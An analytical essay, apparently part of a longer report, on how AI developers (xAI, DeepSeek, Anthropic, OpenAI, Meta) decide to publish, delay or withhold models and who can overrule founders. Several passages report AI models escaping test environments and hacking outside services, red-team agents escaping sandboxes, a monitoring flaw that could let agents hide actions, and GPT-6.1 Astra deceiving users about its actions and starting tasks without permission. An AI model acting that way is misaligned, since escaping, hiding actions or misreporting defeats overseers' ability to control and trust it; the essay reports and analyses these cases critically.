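xAI published Grok-1 four months after introducing the chatbot and Grok 2 a year after its launch. By December 2026, 22 months had passed since the launch of Grok 3. An old model is less useful to developers, though also less dangerous if misused, so a cautious developer might choose to wait. But Musk tied the releases to the progress of the next model and not to safety tests, so caution probably does not explain the delay.

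Musk also misses deadlines that have nothing to do with openness. In June 2026, he said SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) notes that this did not happen. In July, he promised to publish, within a month, all the code that touches the social network X and to have outsiders audit it, according to NDTV Profit's *Open-Source Tesla, Starship Flight And More* (2026). In September, SpaceXAI's page still offered only the algorithm for one of X's feeds, though the rest may have been published elsewhere. The late Grok releases may therefore reflect Musk's general optimism about dates more than a change in his views on openness.

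### A licence xAI can take back

The terms also became stricter. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use Grok-1 permanently, for any purpose. The November 2025 version of the Grok 2 licence is revocable (xAI, 2025). Businesses may use the model only if they follow xAI's acceptable-use policy, and nobody may use it to train another general-purpose model. Users who break the terms must delete their copies, and anyone who joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes intellectual property loses the licence. One clause forbids training other models on Grok 2's outputs, but a later one disclaims any restriction on outputs, so users cannot be sure what the licence permits.

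A company that builds on Grok 2 therefore depends on xAI's continued goodwill in a way that a company using Grok-1 does not. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* argues that the model does not meet any definition of open source, and calls Musk's criticism of OpenAI for being closed ironic. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry also records that xAI released the finished model's weights but not the base model's weights, training code or data.

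xAI probably lost few customers by publishing Grok 2. According to xAI's *Grok 2* download page, the files take up about 500 gigabytes and need eight high-end graphics processors to run. None of the hosting companies connected to Hugging Face offered the model, so customers without that equipment had no easy way to switch to the published version. If Grok 3 would be as hard to use, the risk of losing fees is a poor explanation for withholding it. xAI may have given the release a low priority, or it may want to keep competitors from learning methods that its current models still use.

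xAI did open something newer in July 2026. Security researchers had found that Grok Build, its coding assistant, was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's servers without their explicit consent. Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI published the assistant's source code. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) presents this as letting programmers work entirely on their own machines. But the published code is the software around the model, not the weights of Grok 4.5, which the assistant used. Programmers can inspect what the software sends, but they need another model to work without xAI's servers. The release was still valuable as a response to a privacy scandal, since outsiders could check whether the company had stopped the uploads.

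### xAI's safety framework

Musk has warned for years that AI could threaten human existence. In May 2024, xAI joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft on 10 February that applied only to models not yet in development, and promised a revised version within three months. The revision appeared on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after xAI launched Grok 4. xAI published its safety test results for Grok 4 the same day, so outsiders could not examine them before the launch.

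The August framework covered loss of control and malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It usefully set numerical limits. xAI's models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. They were also to score below 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. Grok 4 passed with 43%. A limit this loose would stop only a very dishonest model, and xAI could rewrite it. California's SB 53 has since made such changes harder to hide.

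### When Grok produced harmful output

The framework's tests did not cover Grok's best-known failures. In May 2025, the chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, stop employees from altering them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

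Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI quickly deleted posts, restricted the chatbot and apologised, explaining that a code update had exposed Grok to old instructions for 16 hours. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, without delaying it for the investigation.

xAI also seems to have let its promise of transparency lapse. On SpaceXAI's GitHub page in September 2026, the collection of published prompts showed no update since 18 November 2025, although the company had released several models in between. Unless it had used the same prompts for ten months, the public could no longer review the changes.

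Outside pressure had more effect in January 2026. Users of X had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, but X announced on 14 January that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from making such edits. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in February.

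The January decision comes close to meeting the test for governance that binds a founder. Governments that Musk could not replace used their legal powers, and the company restricted a feature after he had criticised them for intervening. But X also had to consider advertisers and app stores, so regulators may not have been the only cause. The company could restrict the feature only because it ran the image model on its own servers and had not published the weights.

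### From benefit corporation to SpaceX subsidiary

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up this status by 9 May 2024, ten weeks after Musk sued OpenAI. xAI did not announce the change, and it is not publicly known who voted for it. The change probably made little difference to Grok's releases, because the duty that came with the status was already weak and outsiders could not enforce it. But it shows that a founder can abandon a public commitment of this kind more than a year before the public finds out.

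On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X, and on 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both mergers as transactions between entities under common control, so Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. One investor told Reuters that Musk had not asked investors to approve the merger with X. It is less clear how minority shareholders or independent directors at SpaceX and xAI took part in the second merger. The Next Web reports that that merger valued xAI at about $250 billion, a fifth of the combined company.

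The second merger gave Grok a richer parent company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the combined company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion. Fortune (2026) attributes 2025's operating loss largely to the Starship rocket. But The Next Web puts the annual profit of the launch and satellite broadband businesses at roughly $8 billion, which suggests that AI and X lost a lot of money, although the two reports may measure profit differently. SpaceX's other shareholders now help pay for Grok but have little say over how SpaceX releases it.

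### What SpaceX's shareholders can do

The listing reduced Musk's share of SpaceX's votes from 85.1% to a little over 82%. He chooses most of the board through his Class B shares. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, he can also elect the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all votes.

Musk could sell most of his shares and still choose most of the directors through Class B, provided that the shares he sold became ordinary ones and the charter set no higher minimum. According to investingLive's figures for May, Class B made up about 46% of all shares, and people other than Musk held 6.4% of it. If they kept their shares, Musk could outvote them by keeping slightly more than 6.4% of the original Class B, which is about 3% of the company (6.4% of 46%). Zuckerberg, by contrast, has about 61% of the votes at Meta and would lose his majority after selling about a third of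 all his shares.

Fortune reports that in January 2026 SpaceX also granted Musk a billion Class B shares that depend on performance targets. The grant would give him up to ten billion more votes, whereas most founders lose voting power as their companies issue stock.

SpaceX's directors also appear unable to dismiss Musk. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from a group of fund overseers, who pointed out that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board. Musk controls that vote, so he could lose these positions only if he agreed to it. At most companies, including those with a controlling founder, the board can dismiss the chief executive if it accepts the consequences. A SpaceX director who thought a version of Grok was too dangerous to release could not threaten Musk with dismissal.

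SpaceX shareholders who want to sue face mandatory arbitration as well as the limits that Texas law allows. Wang reports that the filing also restricts where they can bring claims. Lawsuits rarely stop a company from releasing a product, but they often make internal messages public. SpaceX's rules make that less likely. Arbitration is usually private, so even a successful claim might reveal little about who approved a release and what they knew.

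In 2024 Musk wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, and threatened to build AI elsewhere if he did not get them (Gould and Ludlow, 2026, *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk*). He said this was "not so much that I could control the company, even if I go bonkers". He has more than three times that share at SpaceX, so if 25% was meant to give other shareholders some protection against his bad judgement, SpaceX's shareholders do not have that protection.

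### DeepSeek's founder and his reasons

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. Reports put his control at about 84%. That figure is uncertain, and a later funding round may have reduced his share, but he would still control the company even if the figure were moderately wrong.

Liang explained his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. He argued that when a technology is changing quickly, secrecy protects a company only temporarily, as rivals had shown by catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned. He said the company lost little by publishing, and that doing so gave its engineers a sense of achievement and helped attract talent. He called open source more cultural than commercial, and said that DeepSeek would not become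 closed.

His explanation combines conviction with self-interest, so it does not show which mattered more. But DeepSeek's conduct matched it closely over the following year and a half. DeepSeek had published its first models in November 2023, and it then published the weights of V2, V3 and the reasoning model R1 at launch. It did the same with updates through V3.2 in December 2025. A partial exception was an early preview of R1, which it offered only on its website in November 2024, two months before releasing the full model openly.

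DeepSeek loosened its licences over time, while xAI tightened its own. The licence for DeepSeek's early models allowed commercial use but prohibited certain applications, including military ones. From R1 onwards, DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify or sell the models, or use them to train others. Tech Newsday places DeepSeek at the permissive end of the range for this reason. Like most developers of open models, DeepSeek has not published its training data, though its technical papers describe its methods in unusual detail.

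DeepSeek sold access to its models even though anyone could download them. In March 2025, it disclosed that running them for a day cost about $87,000 in computing power and would have earned $562,000 if every user had paid the full price for R1. Actual revenue was much lower because the website and app were free and the company offered discounts. Still, an efficient host can charge for a model that others can download, at least while few of them can run it as cheaply.

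DeepSeek has been no more careful about misuse than xAI. In September 2025, an American government centre that tests AI models reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Independent confirmation would be useful, since the US government competes with China. But even if DeepSeek's safeguards were stronger, users could remove them from published weights, so a cautious developer would have to consider whether to publish a model at all. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had not published a safety framework explaining when it would decide against publishing one.

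### Pressure from Beijing and from investors

Liang answers to the Chinese state regardless of his votes in the company. Chinese rules require public AI services to pass a security assessment and follow official limits on political content. Liang met the premier on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and President Xi Jinping in February, after the model had made the company famous. In March, The Information reported that some employees had to hand in their passports. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the model. If this is accurate, the state has influenced when DeepSeek could release a model, though not whether it published the weights.

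Chinese policy has so far favoured openness. In August 2025, China's cabinet included support for open-source AI in its plan for spreading the technology through the economy. DeepSeek was publishing its models before it had attracted much official attention, so this support cannot be the original reason for its openness, but it makes that openness easier to maintain. If Beijing came to regard the best weights as a strategic asset, it could press Liang to withhold them, and his majority would not protect him. Of the investors who joined in June 2026, only a state fund has voting rights, according to press reports, though it cannot outvote him.

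The other investors cannot force Liang to close DeepSeek's models. But they could influence him by offering or refusing more money, because a company that raises billions of dollars for computing power may soon need more. DeepSeek could most easily afford openness when a profitable hedge fund financed it and did not ask for a quick return.

### Why the two companies differ

| | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
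| Founder's voting power | More than 82% after listing | About 84% (reported) |
| Founder's economic stake | About 42% to 50% | Nearly 90% before June 2026 |
| Time from launch to published weights | 4 months, then 12; no confirmed release of Grok 3 | Usually none (to December 2025) |
| Change in licence terms | Stricter | Looser |
| Early funding | Outside investors | Liang's hedge fund |

The founders' economic stakes differ more than their votes, but this difference does not explain their release decisions. A founder who values openness at $1 billion would accept a company loss of up to $2 billion with a 50% stake, but only about $1.1 billion with a 90% stake. Musk has the smaller stake, so he would bear a smaller share of any loss from openness than Liang would. Liang still publishes more, which suggests that he values openness more or that it costs his company less.

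DeepSeek probably loses less business by publishing its weights. American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips, and in the 36Kr interview Liang named chips, not money, as his main problem. A company that cannot serve every customer loses little when some of them run its model elsewhere. Publication also brings DeepSeek customers it would otherwise not have, because many foreign businesses would hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese company but can use its weights on their own machines.

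SpaceX has plenty of computing power and sells much of it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, will pay $150 million a month through 2029. Open models should help a company that sells computing power, because anyone who runs them needs chips. By this reasoning, SpaceX has more to gain from publishing Grok than it did before the merger.

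But Musk wants Grok to become the main business. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reports his prediction that AI will provide 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years. That ambition gives the company a reason to keep its best models closed, even if they earn little now. Competition gives it a reason to release them, because a developer that is behind its rivals gives up less by publishing. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) cites data showing that the Grok app's average daily users fell by 28% between April and early July 2026. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, relates the release of Grok 2 to China's lead in open models, where a year-old American model under a restrictive licence was unlikely to attract many developers.

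The founders' convictions may also differ. Liang described openness as part of DeepSeek's culture and built his recruitment around it. Musk released Grok-1, his clearest act of openness, just after suing OpenAI, when the release helped him answer the charge of hypocrisy. With only two companies, in different countries, nobody can separate the effect of the founders' convictions from the effects of chips, funding and politics. Comparing DeepSeek before and after it took on new investors may be more informative. If it keeps publishing its best models when it has to earn a return on their money, a lack of commercial pressure will be a less convincing explanation for its openness.

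## Decisions to delay, restrict or withhold models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models, so their release decisions are mostly about when to sell access and to whom. In 2026 each company temporarily withheld a powerful model and paused some training, and Meta delayed a product. No American law required any of this. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a promise that could have required it to pause.

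### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures that a model's abilities called for. The commitment depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, so it applied even if a competitor was about to overtake the company.

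Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead. Suppose that Anthropic and a rival are level, and that Anthropic's next model could help an attacker in ways its safeguards cannot yet block. Anthropic may now continue, whereas the 2023 wording required it to stop. Leading developers are often close together, so this exception could apply much of the time.

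Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the means to do safety research. In Gan's calculations on racing, one laboratory's restraint achieves little, which supports Kaplan's point. But the argument is a stronger case for continuing to train models than for releasing them, because a company that keeps training but refuses to sell an unsafe model can still do safety research on it as long as its money lasts.

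Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed limits, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A promise that lapses when competitors are close is also a problem, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted on the rewrite but could not veto it.

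### The restricted release of Mythos

About six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic still held back a model. It announced Claude Mythos at the start of April but offered a preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's reason was that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, including power, water and telecommunications companies, all of which had to meet its security requirements. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

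Anthropic said it would not make its Mythos model widely available without "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of its cyber capabilities. After about two months, the company released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, in June, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports.

Dario Amodei counts the delay among the choices that cost Anthropic money, but the amount is unknown. The restricted release also had commercial benefits, since it gave the company a reason to work closely with some of the largest buyers of software and gave those buyers time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It did not win over the whole American government, and the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

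Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the company to hold Mythos back. If so, they took an interest in a particular model, which their power to choose directors does not require. But Amodei presents the delay as his own choice, so the trustees were agreeing with him, and their encouragement is not evidence that they could have stopped a launch he wanted.

### Training pauses after the July break-ins

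In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection.

OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause put future revenue at risk more than current sales.

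OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they use when running. This overhead continues after a pause ends. With a fixed number of chips, it would cut the monitored work by about a sixth, because 100 units of computing would cover about 83 units of work and 17 of monitoring.

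The monitoring also means that staff can now stop a training task without waiting for Sam Altman. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Anthropic at first took the opposite position. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the two companies as having swapped their usual roles. But Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that, about two weeks after the statement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. That pause may have been under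 way when Anthropic made the August statement. The two are consistent if the statement was about catastrophic risks under proper safeguards and the pause was about faulty test environments, but customers and regulators who read the statement in August would have had the wrong impression of what the company was doing.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and said the pause had lasted 11 days when training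 resumed on 1 October. It must therefore have begun around 20 September, before the disclosure. The activity on government websites probably didn't cause the pause, though it may have influenced when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from restricted environments, sometimes reaching the live internet. This is good evidence that the pause had a purpose beyond public relations, but the evidence that it lasted long enough is weaker. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and it judged for itself whether it had met that condition. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research,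 another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the repairs.

### Astra delayed, its successor shelved

OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, and concluded on 7 August that it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the resulting slowdown possibly the first public case of a laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic's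 restriction of Mythos four months earlier has a better claim to be first, unless only delays in development count.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While solving it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

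OpenAI could release a model that reached the Critical level if it had stronger safeguards, and the company judged that the ones it had added to Astra were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch what gets past the model. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, and it both designed the tests and decided what result was good enough.

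OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the finding of 7 August. OpenAI first limited it to businesses and gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber functions. The model may not have been finished at the time of the finding, so the safety work probably delayed it by less than 27 days.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but postponed it over safety concerns. The model wrote better than earlier models and was better at working on long tasks without human help, but it deceived users more often than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use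 outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls OpenAI's decision a delay, while Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, calls it a cancellation. InfoCity explains the difference by reporting that OpenAI decided not to release this version but intended to train its underlying model further and use it for later GPT-6 models. Most of the money spent on training was therefore not wasted. OpenAI could also sell the existing Astra, which had been on the market for less than four weeks and was its best-behaved model so far in the company's own tests. Withholding an improved version cost OpenAI much less than withholding Astra itself would have.

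OpenAI's decision is still the clearest example in 2026 of test results stopping a planned release. The reported failures concerned honesty and staying within limits, and OpenAI acted without anyone outside the company first being harmed. NPR attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives met President Trump and Altman was due to speak at the company's developer conference, so it also had a reputational reason to look careful that week.

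Much less is known about Meta's delay. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure. He gave no test results or dates. He also had a reason to emphasise the delay, because he was arguing that companies do not need to slow down together. Without the original launch plan, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was for ordinary engineering.

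### Slowing down together or alone

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and between countries. Altman and Elon Musk supported it, but Zuckerberg did not (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Their positions do not correspond to how much power each has to slow his own company.

| Executive | Position in September 2026 | Power to slow his own company |
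|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Companies and countries should coordinate | Runs the company, with founders' votes split seven ways |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Supports Amodei's proposal | Decides on releases, and the foundation's safety committee can also halt one |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | Supports Amodei's proposal | Elects the board, which cannot dismiss him |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Each company should set its own safe pace | Holds a majority of the votes |

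Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. He added that Meta had not called for everyone else to delay before it would do so itself. This is a fair criticism of an executive who demands a joint slowdown and does nothing until he gets one, but it is less fair to Amodei and Altman, whose companies had both paused some training before the proposal. When Altman announced OpenAI's August pause, he wrote that the field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

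The criticism applies more to Musk. He could slow Grok's development without anyone's permission, yet he had promised a new model every month. Supporting a joint plan requires little of him until the other companies agree on terms.

Liability is also a weaker incentive than Zuckerberg suggests. It works when a victim can identify the company responsible and prove the loss, as Hugging Face probably could. A company pays for much less of the harm when thousands of people each lose a little or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. In those cases, a rule that applied to every company would prevent more harm than each company's self-interest.

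Zuckerberg recommended devoting most computing power to serving people rather than to systems that improve themselves, which would leave humans more control over the pace of research. This also fits the business of his company, whose advantage is its billions of users, just as a joint slowdown would suit a company that feared it would lose too much by pausing alone.

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements, which would also bind OpenAI's competitors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A statute would avoid the risk of breaking antitrust law that competitors take when they agree among themselves to delay products. But large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so regulation could also benefit OpenAI.

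The best argument against slowing down is that defenders also need advanced models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, since they could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2026), he warned against using that need as an excuse for recklessness. His argument supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI plans to do with Astra's cyber functions, but it gives much less support to releasing models to everyone immediately.

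Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety requirements, and that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. By this standard, an 11-day pause could be long enough and a six-month pause too short, depending on what the company had to fix. Outsiders can apply the standard only if they know the requirements and can check the fixes.

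### Pressure from employees

Employees of AI companies also applied pressure through an open letter in July 2026, although such a letter gives them no vote on releases. Axios reported that by mid-August all the frontier companies had settled on the mild term "pacing" and jointly signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Signing committed them to little, because a company can promise to pace itself without saying what would make it stop.

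Employees' ability to leave gives them more influence. Shortly before the August announcement, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The departures could have influenced the announcement, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and Freedman was giving an outsider's opinion.

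Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their threat to resign is credible even at a company with a controlling founder. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, but he can't use them to stop researchers from leaving. Employees can also use this pressure to support a chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did when they brought Altman back in 2023.

### Listings, rivals and the cost of break-ins

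In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them conflicting reasons when considering a pause. Investors pay for growth, so a long delay could lower the share price. But investors also dislike lawsuits and investigations, and another break-in shortly before a listing could cost a company more than losing a few weeks of training. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose were long enough to address concerns about lawsuits and investigations without raising concerns about growth.

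The summer's pauses did little to slow Anthropic's business. According to its list of *Announcements*, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began presenting its shares to investors the next day. The timing suggests that a director would have found it unusually hard to ask for another month before the release. It does not prove that the company rushed the safety tests, because any company wants a strong new product when it meets investors.

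OpenAI was under similar pressure from its rivals. It promoted Astra at launch as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor describes it as trying to regain the initiative. Yet it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later. A company facing strong competition may still withhold a model, at least when it already has a competitive one on sale.

OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. The training pauses followed break-ins of this kind, so fear of liability and reputational damage could explain them even if no charter or board played a part. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI held them back on the basis of what the models could do or had done in testing.

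None of these decisions shows how a company would behave if caution seriously hurt its business. OpenAI's two pauses took about 25 days in total. A chief executive who accepts delays of that length may still refuse to withhold a flagship model for a year while a competitor sells an equivalent one. Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation.

### Whether an overseer overruled a chief executive

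There is no publicly known case of a board, trust or committee overruling a chief executive on the release of a frontier model.

| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it publicly | Known role of a board, trust or committee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | The company, and later Amodei | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| Anthropic pauses some training | The company | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | The company and Altman | None known |
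| OpenAI delays parts of Astra | The company | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | The company | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain | None known |
| Meta delays Muse | Zuckerberg | None known |

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI had planned to launch it and findings by the company's own staff prevented the launch. But the safety team works for Altman, who could have rejected its advice. There is no evidence that he wanted to release the model despite the results, and he had publicly supported slowing down two weeks earlier. Management stopped the release without any known order from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

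The committee may still have influenced the decision, since a quiet veto leaves no public record. Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and using it, and for OpenAI only the existence of the right is publicly documented.

At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the trust would have had difficulty stopping a release that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the listing. The trust had chosen three directors and left its fourth seat vacant. The other three directors included Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, he could have decided the matter himself. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

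## Direct contests between directors and executives

No board is known to have stopped a frontier release, but people with formal powers have fought executives and owners over other matters. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and Meta's directors spent much of 2026 bargaining with Mark Zuckerberg over a new kind of share. Elon Musk went to court to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. DeepMind's founders tried for years to gain more independence from Google, which bought the London laboratory in 2014. The challengers have gained most at Meta, where the dispute was about shareholders' money and the directors had legal bargaining power.

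### OpenAI, November 2023

The board of OpenAI's non-profit formally controlled the commercial business. Directors chose their own successors, so shareholders could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had advised its investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders, who together made up a majority of the board, voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

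According to Stokel-Walker, the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Sutskever supplied some in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath for Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him.

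Toner's account, from a May 2024 podcast, is more relevant to releases. She said that the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board had no chance to stop the launch. But the directors were objecting to what Altman told them, not trying to block a particular model.

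Murati took over as interim chief executive and soon joined the effort to bring Altman back. The directors had no other successor ready. They approached Dario Amodei about leading OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and he declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

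On Monday, employees circulated a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised each of them a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer.

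### Why the vote did not hold

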